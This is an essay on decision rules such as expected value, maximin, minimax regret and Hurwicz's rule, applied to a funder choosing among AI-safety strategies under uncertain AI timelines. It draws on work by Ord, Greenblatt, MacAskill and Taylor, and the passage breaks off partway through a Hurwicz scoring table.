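# Expected Value, Minimax Regret, Robust Satisficing and Info-Gap as Rules for Choosing an AI Strategy

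## Choosing an AI strategy without agreed probabilities

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. Under its best-known rule, expected value, the chooser takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average result. Several rival rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the chooser takes the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, the chooser considers how far each action could fall short of the best one available, and takes the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Statisticians and economists developed these rules for other purposes, but people planning for advanced AI now have to choose among them, because they must decide what to work on before anyone knows when the technology will arrive or how hard it will be to control.

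A philanthropic funder has a fixed sum to commit this year and wants the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, to go well. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives markers such as AI doubling the global rate of technological progress, making half of all people permanently unemployable, or being able to take over from humanity if its goals went wrong. The timeline is how long the world has until transformative AI arrives. Five years and twenty-five years are both reasonable guesses, and *Broad Timelines* gives its author's 80 per cent interval as 3 to 100 years.

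Forethought's essay argues against waiting for better evidence, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, when only hurried and blunt measures will remain. The funder also cannot simply adopt the most convenient date. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot plan for a quiet year just because a quiet year is also credible.

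This argument is strongest against delaying slow work. The funder can spend money later, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists stock market growth as one advantage of a long timeline. So the funder has some reason to hold back part of the sum. But a research field that nobody starts this year has one year less to grow.

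### Unknown outcomes and unknown odds

Not knowing what will happen is different from not knowing how likely it is. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gives the classic account, and one of its examples is an urn of red and black balls. Someone who has counted the balls knows the odds but not which colour will be drawn next. Someone who has looked in without counting has an estimate of the odds. Someone who has heard only that the urn holds both colours has no opinion about the numbers.

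Knight used "risk" for cases in which one can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for cases in which one cannot. An insurer does not know which house will burn, but it can pool thousands of similar houses so that the losses become a predictable cost. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory has no such pool, because the decision is so nearly unique that nobody could find enough similar ones to work out a frequency.

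The arrival of transformative AI looks much more like the factory than the house, because no one has a record of earlier arrivals. Knight allowed that nothing is wholly unique, and that one can always form a class by loosening what counts as similar. For instance, a forecaster could group AI with steam power and electricity, but the resulting frequency would depend heavily on which technologies they included.

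The funder can still write down a number. Knight insisted that business people do this all the time. They estimate the outcome, then estimate how far to trust that estimate, and their actions depend as much on the second judgement as on the first. Many later economists rejected his distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argue that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the outcomes, so every unknown can be treated as a probability. This may well be right as a description of choices already made, but it is less help to a funder who has yet to choose and wants to know which probabilities to use.

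Policy analysts now use a broader idea, deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND, defines it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's current page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses almost the same wording.

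The funder could face all three troubles at once:

- Models: Forethought's research note expects AI to speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs and more chip production, with the fastest of these loops probably coming first. Someone who doubts that the loops are strong has a different picture of what an early arrival would look like.
- Probabilities: the experts' dates lie decades apart.
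- Values: one funder may care mostly about preventing an AI takeover, another about the quality of a future in which no takeover happens but a handful of people hold most of the power. These two could share every forecast and still rank the same grants differently.

Lempert and colleagues accept averaging where its assumptions hold, and grant that formal decision analysis is then the only logically consistent basis for a decision. But they argue that the assumptions fail over the long term, because nobody knows the likelihood of a radical invention or a political revolution, and either could outweigh everything else. Consulting more experts does not fix this, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. A policy that is best for one set of likelihoods may then do badly if those likelihoods are wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty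 and the Great Acceleration*, adds that under such conditions, advice based on prediction can often undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions.

The 2003 study was about horizons of 25, 50 or 100 years, much longer than the five years in which AI might arrive. But its definition of deep uncertainty does not mention length of time, and disagreement over models, probabilities and values is enough to meet it. The study's method also includes a use for probabilities. Late in an analysis, when only a few unknowns remain, an analyst can assign probabilities to them and check how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. This is easy to do for a problem as small as the funder's.

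### The timeline table

A strategy is one of the courses of action the funder is comparing. A state is one way the world might turn out. The funder's problem has two states, one in which transformative AI arrives soon, in about five years, and one in which it arrives later, in about twenty-five. A payoff is a number for how good a strategy's result is in a given state. The payoffs here are made up for illustration, and zero means the result is the same as it would have been without the funder's money.

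| Strategy | Soon | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 8 | 1 |
| Field-building | 0 | 12 |
| General capacity | 5 | 6 |
| Split programme | 3 | 9 |

The crash programme hires experienced people at once and puts them to work on today's AI systems with today's safety techniques. Forethought's research note rates detailed plans that use techniques ready now as most valuable on short timelines, so the payoff there is 8. After twenty-five years most of the work would be obsolete. Nine years before Forethought's essay appeared, neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they run on, existed. The payoff for "later" is still 1, because people hired for urgent work form a research community that can turn to other problems if the emergency does not come.

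Field-building pays for doctoral students, new research groups and teaching. Its results come slowly at first but grow large. Forethought's essay describes a first meeting with one of the founders of AI governance, the study of how societies should steer AI, when the term meant nothing to the writer. Ten years later the field had hundreds of practitioners. Forethought's note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with money and careers, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. Such growth compounds, so at 10 per cent a field reaches 1.6 times its starting size in five years and 6.7 times in twenty. Movements can also die out or drift from their purpose, so the 12 assumes reasonable luck.

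The 0 for "soon" is too low, because some students would finish within five years and do useful work. According to the note, outreach to students is much less valuable on short timelines, but not worthless, even though its short case is 2027, which is less than five years away. The table rounds down to make the contrast clear. Using 1 instead would not change any choice in this section.

General capacity means evaluators who can test AI systems for dangerous abilities, monitoring of what developers are building, and officials with expertise. All of this is useful whichever date proves right, so the two payoffs, 5 and 6, are close together. Forethought's note supports the general idea, since it finds many strategies beneficial across a range of timelines. But general capacity falls short of the best strategy in either state. Evaluators find faults but leave others to fix them, which is a drawback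 when time is short. Over decades, a group of evaluators does not grow as a field that trains its own students does.

The split programme divides the money evenly between field-building and general capacity. If results rose in proportion to spending, it would score 2.5 and 9. The table has 3 instead of 2.5, on the assumption that when time is short the first evaluators hired do more good than the last.

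The best payoff is 12 for "later" and 8 for "soon", but this ranking is open to dispute. One reason for it is that money can do only so much when time is short. In its note, Forethought doubts that new projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars on a short timeline, because there would be too few trained people. But if AI came early, fewer people would be working on the problem, so each might have more leverage, meaning that the same effort would change the outcome more. Someone who believes this would raise the 8 or lower the 12.

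One strategy dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The funder can reject a dominated strategy without knowing how likely AI is to arrive early. For example, general capacity would dominate a fifth option with payoffs of 4 and 5. None of the four strategies in the table dominates another. In "soon", they rank from best to worst as crash programme, general capacity, split programme, field-building, and in "later" the order is reversed. Switching to a strategy that does better if AI comes early therefore means doing worse if it comes late, so the funder needs a rule for trading one against the other.

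### What the rules choose

| Rule | What the funder compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 30% chance of "soon" | Average payoff | Field-building |
| Expected value, 70% chance of "soon" | Average payoff | Crash programme |
| Maximin | Worst payoff | General capacity |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best payoff in the same state | Split programme |

Every strategy is the best choice under some assumptions. Two people who both use expected value can choose opposite strategies because one thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive early and the other thinks it probably will. Two people who assign no probabilities can also disagree, if one fears a bad result and the other fears missing a much better one.

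Other rules need a further decision from the funder before they give an answer. The Hurwicz rule scores each strategy by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, and the funder must choose the weights. In robust satisficing, the funder sets a threshold for a good enough result and looks for the strategy that meets it over the widest range of conditions. Info-gap, a theory by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a required result, and the funder then finds out how wrong the estimate can be before each strategy misses the requirement. Robust Decision Making, which grew out of the RAND work, tests strategies in a great many computed states instead of two and uses the failures to improve the strategies.

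Most of these comparisons make sense only if equal differences between payoffs represent equal differences in value. The step from 5 to 8 in "soon" has to be worth as much as the step from 6 to 9 in "later". The payoffs therefore have to measure value itself. Percentage points off the chance of an AI takeover would not be a safe unit, because the worth of averting a takeover depends on how good the future would otherwise be, and Forethought's note argues that this varies with the date of arrival. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so adding 10 to every payoff or doubling every payoff changes none of the choices in the table above.

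If the funder raises only the 12 for field-building to 20, the order of the payoffs stays the same, since 12 was already the highest in the table. But at a 70 per cent chance of "soon", field-building's expected value rises from 3.6 to 6.0, passing the crash programme's 5.9. Minimax regret also switches from the split programme to field-building. Maximin still picks general capacity, because it uses only the order of the payoffs.

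## Expected value: weighting each AI future by its probability and by what can be changed in it

The expected value of each strategy in the timeline table depends on p, the probability that transformative AI arrives soon. The probability that it arrives later is 1 − p, so the crash programme has an expected value of 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p.

| Strategy | Expected value | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | Best when p is |
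|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 1 + 7p | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | above 0.625 |
| Field-building | 12 − 12p | 9.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | below 0.5 |
| General capacity | 6 − p | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.6 to 0.625 |
| Split programme | 9 − 6p | 7.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The funder chooses general capacity only if p falls in a band 0.025 wide, and nobody can estimate the arrival of AI that precisely. Small changes to the made-up payoffs can also widen the band or eliminate it. If general capacity were worth 5.5 in "soon" instead of 5, it would be the best choice for p between about 0.55 and 0.67, but at 4.8 it would never be the best.

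An error in p does little harm near 0.6, because all four strategies score between 4.8 and 5.4 there. Larger errors do more harm, especially overestimates. A funder who acts on 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.3 gets a crash programme worth 3.1 instead of field-building worth 8.4. A funder who makes the opposite mistake gets 3.6 instead of 5.9.

### Savage, Wald and the argument from consistency

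The best-known defence of the rule comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage treated an action as a list of its results in each state, which is what a row of the timeline table is. He set out seven conditions that a person's ranking of all such lists should meet to be reasonable. The first is that the person can compare any two actions, and prefers A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. The second is the sure-thing principle: if two actions bring the same result in some state, that result should make no difference to which action the person prefers. Two more require that the ranking of results stays the same from state to state, and that the size of a prize does not affect which event the person would rather bet on. The other three are more technical.

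Savage proved that anyone who meets all seven conditions ranks actions as if by expected value, using one set of probabilities for the states and one scale of value for the results.

Much of the case against maximin rests on the sure-thing principle. Suppose two programmes are both worth 1 if AI arrives later, but if it arrives soon, the first is worth 8 and the second 5. A funder who uses maximin is indifferent, because each has a worst payoff of 1. If late arrival made both programmes worth 10 instead, the funder would prefer the first, because its worst payoff would be 8 rather than 5. But in both versions the programmes are worth the same if AI arrives later, so it is hard to see why that possibility should affect the choice between them.

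Not everyone accepts the sure-thing principle. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic counterexample in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets adds a win on yellow to each bet in the first, so the principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability for black can explain both choices. These people are avoiding odds they do not know, and some of them stand by their choices after hearing the argument.

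A funder cannot derive p from the seven conditions, since a funder who sets it at 0.2 and one who sets it at 0.7 can both satisfy all of them. The first condition is also demanding, because a funder who cannot say whether field-building is better than a crash programme does not yet have the complete ranking that Savage started from. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life as one decision covering every possible state, and meant his theory for small, closed problems. Choosing between four grants could be such a problem, if two dates are a fair summary of the future.

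In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald gave another argument for expected value, starting from the idea that nobody should choose a dominated option. He showed that, under certain conditions, every undominated option either maximizes expected value for some set of probabilities or is a limit of options that do. In the simplest case, the number of states is finite and the chooser may pick between options at random.

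A random choice between two strategies can dominate a third that neither dominates alone. Suppose a fifth strategy were worth 4 in "soon" and 7 in "later". No strategy in the table would dominate it, but no value of p would make it the best either. A funder who tossed a coin between general capacity and the split programme could expect 4 in "soon" and 7.5 in "later", which dominates the fifth strategy.

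All four strategies in the table pass Wald's test, since each is the best for some p. Two of them are general capacity, which is the best choice under maximin, and the split programme, which is the best choice under minimax regret. So a funder could pick either without considering p, and Wald's theorem would give no reason to object. Wald thought minimax, which limits the worst expected loss, was a reasonable rule for someone who has no prior probabilities.

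The argument is stronger when the funder makes many choices. Suppose that in one grant round the funder gives up 3 points in "soon" to gain 2 in "later". This raises expected value only if p is below 0.4. In the next round, the funder gives up 3 points in "later" to gain 2 in "soon", which raises expected value only if p is above 0.6. If payoffs add up, the two trades together leave the funder 1 point worse off whether AI arrives soon or later. A funder who used the same p in both rounds would not have made both trades.

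Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that maximising expected value with precise probabilities is basically the right aim, though he grants that nothing in philosophy forces anyone to adopt it. He thinks a rival rule could avoid sure losses and still be a bad rule, because avoiding them is easy. He also criticises holding a range of probabilities and acting only when an action looks good across the whole range. He argues that a range covering every plausible belief would run almost from 0 to 1, so the person would never do anything. The timeline table supports this argument, since no strategy in it beats another at every p.

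Greenblatt prefers to act on a best estimate and to account for possible error within that estimate, for instance by being more wary of actions that could do great harm for a small benefit. He calls it a messy empirical question whether people do better in practice by reasoning this way. The answer will depend partly on how accurately people can estimate p.

### Probability times leverage

The payoffs in the timeline table already measure how much the funder's money would change in each state. AI planners often estimate this leverage separately, then weight each future by its probability multiplied by its leverage. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 20 per cent chance and thinks effort matters three times as much there as in late arrival. The weights are then 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late, so early arrival gets about 43 per cent of the total weight.

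*Timelines to what*, a post in the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, gives the example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40 per cent more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it are exactly tied, because five years of work at 1.4 times the ordinary rate equal seven years at the ordinary rate.

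The writer then replaces the single date with a range of dates for the most important decisions about AI. A rough distribution, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, puts 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. On these weights the degree wins by 63 points to 60. To allow for leverage, the writer then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. The four periods now get 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent, and the degree loses by 60 to 87.

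The multipliers have a weak basis. The writer adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and warns that they may be "totally wrong". But the multiplier for the years before 2029 doesn't have to be as large as 3, because any value above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice.

### MacAskill and Taylor's estimate

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote Forethought's research note of January 2026, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, in answer to a common view among people who work on AI risk. According to this view, effort counts for most if AI arrives very soon, because few people are working on the problem now and because an AI takeover is more likely when there is little time to prepare. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but think they leave out too much. The note leaves aside how likely each date is and compares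 leverage at three possible dates for fully automated AI research and development, meaning AI that can improve AI without human researchers:

- End of 2027: One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. AI speeds up mainly by improving its own software, so its abilities grow very fast. Few industries other than software have adopted it widely, and there is no binding international agreement. The AI safety community is rich from investments in AI companies but has too little time to spend the money well.
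- End of 2035: The United States is still the likelier leader, but China has a substantial chance. Rival companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Institutions have had most of a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
- End of 2045: China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn and save, though it may find few good ways to spend the money if the field is crowded or the work has moved to China. Progress after automation is slower still, so there may be time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour.

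The funder's "soon" of about five years falls between the first two dates, and "later" falls after the third.

Work on AI can improve the future in two ways. It can lower the chance of an AI takeover, or it can make the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize power. A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage*, the newsletter version of the same note, has the formula:

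Gain in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after takeover and 1 is the value of the best future people could achieve. The letter b marks what happens without the planner's effort, and x marks what happens with it. If P is 0.80 and K is 0.20, raising P to 0.81 adds 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, to the expected value. Raising K to 0.21 adds 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is four times as much.

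MacAskill and Taylor give reasons for and against thinking that a planner could reduce takeover risk more if AI arrived early. More time allows money, researchers and knowledge to grow. It also makes a slow build-up more likely, in which planners could pay for thousands of trustworthy AI workers without the usual difficulty of finding and training staff. But on a longer timeline governments and other philanthropists will probably have noticed the problem too, so there is less risk left to remove, and the world may deal with it without the planner's help. Growth in funding is also fragile. Money committed to effective altruism rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

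Taylor and MacAskill think others have neglected one factor, the value of the future if there is no takeover. They estimated it separately by multiplying four probabilities. In each cell below, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
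| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Each row assumes success in the rows above it. "Extreme concentration" means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Values are good enough if careful reflection would turn them into nearly the best ones. The last probability covers failures such as fixing society's values too early or groups with different values not reaching trades that would suit them all.

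Taylor's reasoning on the first row shows why the middle date comes out best. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives China a 10 per cent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist, and puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50 per cent if that happens. The United States has an 85 per cent chance of the same advantage, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it gets one. The total risk is 5 + 18.7 = 23.7 per cent, which leaves the 76 per cent in the table. By 2045 the American part has fallen to about 2.5 points, because a slower build-up gives people more warning of a coup, but the Chinese part has grown from 5 points to 25.

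MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor about whether people with good enough values will hold power, so his final figures are far lower. But the ratios between the two scenarios are fairly similar. The future is worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 54 per cent more on MacAskill's. So on MacAskill's figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at 2027 instead only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there.

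MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start right away meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because people, not money, would be scarce in the 2027 scenario. They therefore advise funders working against takeover to plan for dates closer to 2035. For work on making the future better, they tentatively suggest longer timelines, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in those scenarios. They are unsure whether such work would also achieve more by then. People would understand the problem better, but the safety community is close to the leading AI companies today and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

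The note leaves out how likely each date is, so a planner has to add the probabilities. For example, if 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, aiming at 2027 is better only if the planner could reduce takeover risk more than about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's.

All these figures are weak. MacAskill and Taylor call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and think its simplifying assumptions are too strong. Taylor describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of the last probability. Before doing the exercise, they expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines. They changed their minds mainly because of the growing chance of a Chinese lead, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The calculation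 also contains an arithmetic error. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 is about 75 per cent instead of the published 93. Correcting this does not change the order of the three dates.

MacAskill and Taylor think the numbers matter less than the reminder to count the value of the future at all. This seems right, because a planner who looks only at how far they can cut takeover risk ignores that value, which could differ by half between one date and another.

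### Ord's broad timelines and Greenblatt's reply

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that it is a mistake to pick a side between short and long timelines, because so many informed people disagree that making a narrow forecast means assuming most of them are wrong. Individual forecasters' estimates are also wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading advocate of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

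Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, within his interval of 3 to 100 years. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms to show the uncertainty that a single date leaves out. The chance is 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later terms. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the probability.

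Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. Planning, writing and publishing one, and then waiting for readers to act on it, takes about five years. He used to think it was too late to start. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would have with no deadline. Similar reasoning applies to starting an organisation, completing a doctorate and training students. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

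The 80 per cent figure is right only if effort is equally useful whenever AI arrives. Ord recognises that this is too simple, because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If effort counted three times as much in the one-in-five case where AI comes within five years, using the multiplier from the master's degree example, the book would keep only about 57 per cent of the value of a project that succeeded equally in both cases.

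Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance of happening within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. He grants that there is no consensus on this and that the arguments are not clear-cut, but deferring to other experts changes his estimates little. Full automation of AI research could come before transformative AI, so he and Ord may differ partly because they are forecasting different things.

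His main argument is about leverage. Besides neglect, he thinks that work on a near date is easier to target, because less will have changed by then, and that people think better about concrete problems close at hand. He also expects short timelines to be riskier, and thinks that most work achieves more in riskier worlds. Ord also observes that the world will change a great deal if AI takes longer, but his advice differs. He thinks planners should rely less on the details of today's companies and governments, and be more open to approaches that could not work yet.

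Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since research communities built in a hurry can turn to other problems. But a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Forethought's essay doubted that planning for short timelines does little harm. The commenter objected that AI companies use the possibility that AI is near as a reason to reach the frontier themselves, and then push it forward.

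If that is right, some strategies change the date of arrival. The timeline table cannot show this, because it uses the same p for every strategy. Savage's framework also assumes that an action does not affect which state is true. The funder would need a separate p for each strategy, and a crash programme might then look worse because it made early arrival more likely.

Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a counterargument to focusing on short timelines that resembles MacAskill and Taylor's. If much of the work should aim at a better future rather than at preventing takeover, and that work has more leverage on long timelines, the case for focusing on short ones is weaker. He currently rejects both premises but is very unsure.

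The claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage also has a limit. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues that it depends on the overall level of risk, because extra effort changes the odds most when success and failure are both realistic possibilities. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines, and should focus on those. If they think catastrophe is very likely, they may expect little chance of success unless timelines are long, and should prepare for that case instead.

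Delaney thinks the arguments for shorter timelines are slightly stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. On Ord's distribution, that percentile falls between 2031 and 2038. But Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic, because in principle a planner should weigh an action's effects across all timelines.

The timeline table shows roughly how far apart Ord and Greenblatt are. With Ord's 1 in 5 for p, field-building scores 9.6 and the crash programme 2.4. The crash programme would overtake field-building only if its payoff in "soon" were above 44 instead of 8, or its payoff in "later" above 10 instead of 1. At 50 per cent, Greenblatt's figure for automated AI research, those thresholds drop to 11 and 4. Greenblatt's first argument, about leverage, is a reason to raise the "soon" payoff, and his second is a reason to raise the "later" payoff. At 50 per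 cent, the crash programme ties with field-building and the split programme if those two payoffs rise by a total of 3.

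## Maximin and Hurwicz: judging a strategy by its worst and best outcomes

A funder who finds both a 20 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of early AI believable could compare the payoffs without using probabilities. The simplest way is maximin, the rule Wald studied in *Statistical Decision Functions*. The lowest payoffs in the timeline table are 1 for the crash programme, 0 for field-building, 5 for general capacity and 3 for the split programme. The funder picks general capacity because its lowest payoff is the highest of these.

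Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define maximin as choosing the strategy c that maximises the minimum of w(c, s) over all states s, where w(c, s) is the payoff of c in s. They consider expected value, maximin and minimax regret all reasonable ways to choose among undominated actions, and hold that decision theory does not make any of the three more intelligent than the others. The case for using maximin therefore has to come from the particular decision.

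### When the worst case should decide

The political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, named three conditions that make it plausible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes through them in an article on regulation, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024):

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
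- The chooser cares little about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions held to a high degree. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Risking the bullet for an extra $50 looks foolhardy. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would determine the choice.

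Some decisions about AI could meet these conditions. Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a powerful system now and testing it for another year. Suppose also that immediate release is worth 10 if people can control the system and −1,000 if they cannot, because nobody could undo the damage, and that testing first is worth 9 if the system is controllable and 8 if it is not. Under maximin, the developer tests first. Under expected value, the developer releases the system now only if the chance that it is uncontrollable is below about 1 in 1,000. Experts who put that chance anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent could therefore agree to test first without settling their disagreement.

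But this also means that maximin adds little here, because almost anyone who used expected value would make the same choice. Sunstein discusses the objection that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, because people should obviously remove a catastrophic risk if they give up almost nothing by doing so. The second condition fails in the harder cases, where safety means giving up a lot.

It fails in the timeline table too. The payoffs measure value itself, so a funder who cares little about the difference between 6 and 12 has filled in the table wrongly. The third condition is also doubtful, because a payoff of 0 means only that the money made no difference. A funder who backs field-building and sees AI arrive early has wasted a grant, which is not a harm on the scale of −1,000. (If the table scored whole futures instead, and every strategy shared the same catastrophe, all four would tie.)

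### What a maximin chooser gives up

If field-building were worth 12,000 in "later" instead of 12, a funder using maximin would still choose general capacity. The funder would also switch from general capacity to a new strategy worth 5.1 in both states, giving up 0.9 in "later" to gain 0.1 in "soon".

Economists including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken, because risk aversion presupposes known probabilities, which the chooser does not have. He accepts a version of the objection when people know the rough range of probabilities. If a disaster has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, unlimited spending to prevent it is hard to defend. He also thinks that regulators rarely face complete ignorance, especially over long periods. AI planners are probably not completely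 ignorant either, since Ord's forecast is very wide but still gives some dates a higher probability than others.

Sunstein thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. A regulator following maximin chooses the first. Sunstein thinks this is right if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is minor and 15 is much better than 10. For instance, if a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, a regulator who can easily bear the loss has good reason to reject maximin and allow the technology.

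This comparison requires payoffs on a common scale but no probabilities. In the timeline table, moving from general capacity to the split programme loses 2 points in "soon" and gains 3 in "later". Neither difference is dramatic, so Sunstein's questions do not settle the choice.

Sunstein was harsher about the rule in *Maximin* (2020), where he called it a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allowed that it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. He also compared worst cases with "miracles", technologies that have a low or unknown chance of enormous benefits. An official who considers only the worst that AI could do will ban the miracles too. The 2024 article argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also deprive people of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Even so, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures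 are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

His other main worry is that removing one worst case can create another. *The Paralyzing Principle*, his earlier essay on the precautionary principle, argues that because there are risks on all sides, taking precautions against all of them would rule out every option, including doing nothing. A policy that slows AI down could have this problem. It might lower the risk of takeover by a system that nobody had time to test, but on Taylor's figures, a Chinese lead is also more likely to end in an extreme concentration of power if AI arrives later.

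One reply to the charge of paralysis is that officials get stuck when they take one hazard at a time and forbid whatever might cause it. Under maximin, they instead compare the worst result of every option, including inaction, and choose the least bad. This gives an answer unless the least bad results tie. But it works only if the officials have thought of the hazards each option creates, and adding another possible state of the world to the list can change the choice.

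Limited budgets are another difficulty for maximin. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown odds, and an equal number of lesser dangers with known odds of up to 90 per cent. If it pays to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the lesser dangers that will probably happen. AI funders also have fixed budgets and can imagine many disasters.

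### Hurwicz's weight on the best case

Savage also thought maximin too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed minimax regret instead. In the same year Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a rule that counts the best case as well as the worst. The chooser picks a number a between 0 and 1 and scores each strategy as follows:

Score = a × best payoff + (1 − a) × worst payoff

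If a is 0, this is maximin. If a is 1, the chooser looks only at the best case.

| Strategy | Worst | Best | Hurwicz score | a = 0.2 | a = 0.45 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 1 | 8 | 1 + 7a | 2.4 | 4.15 | 5.2 |
| Field-building | 0 | 12 | 12a | 2.4 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| General capacity | 5 | 6 | 5 + a | 5.2 | 5.45 | 5.6 |
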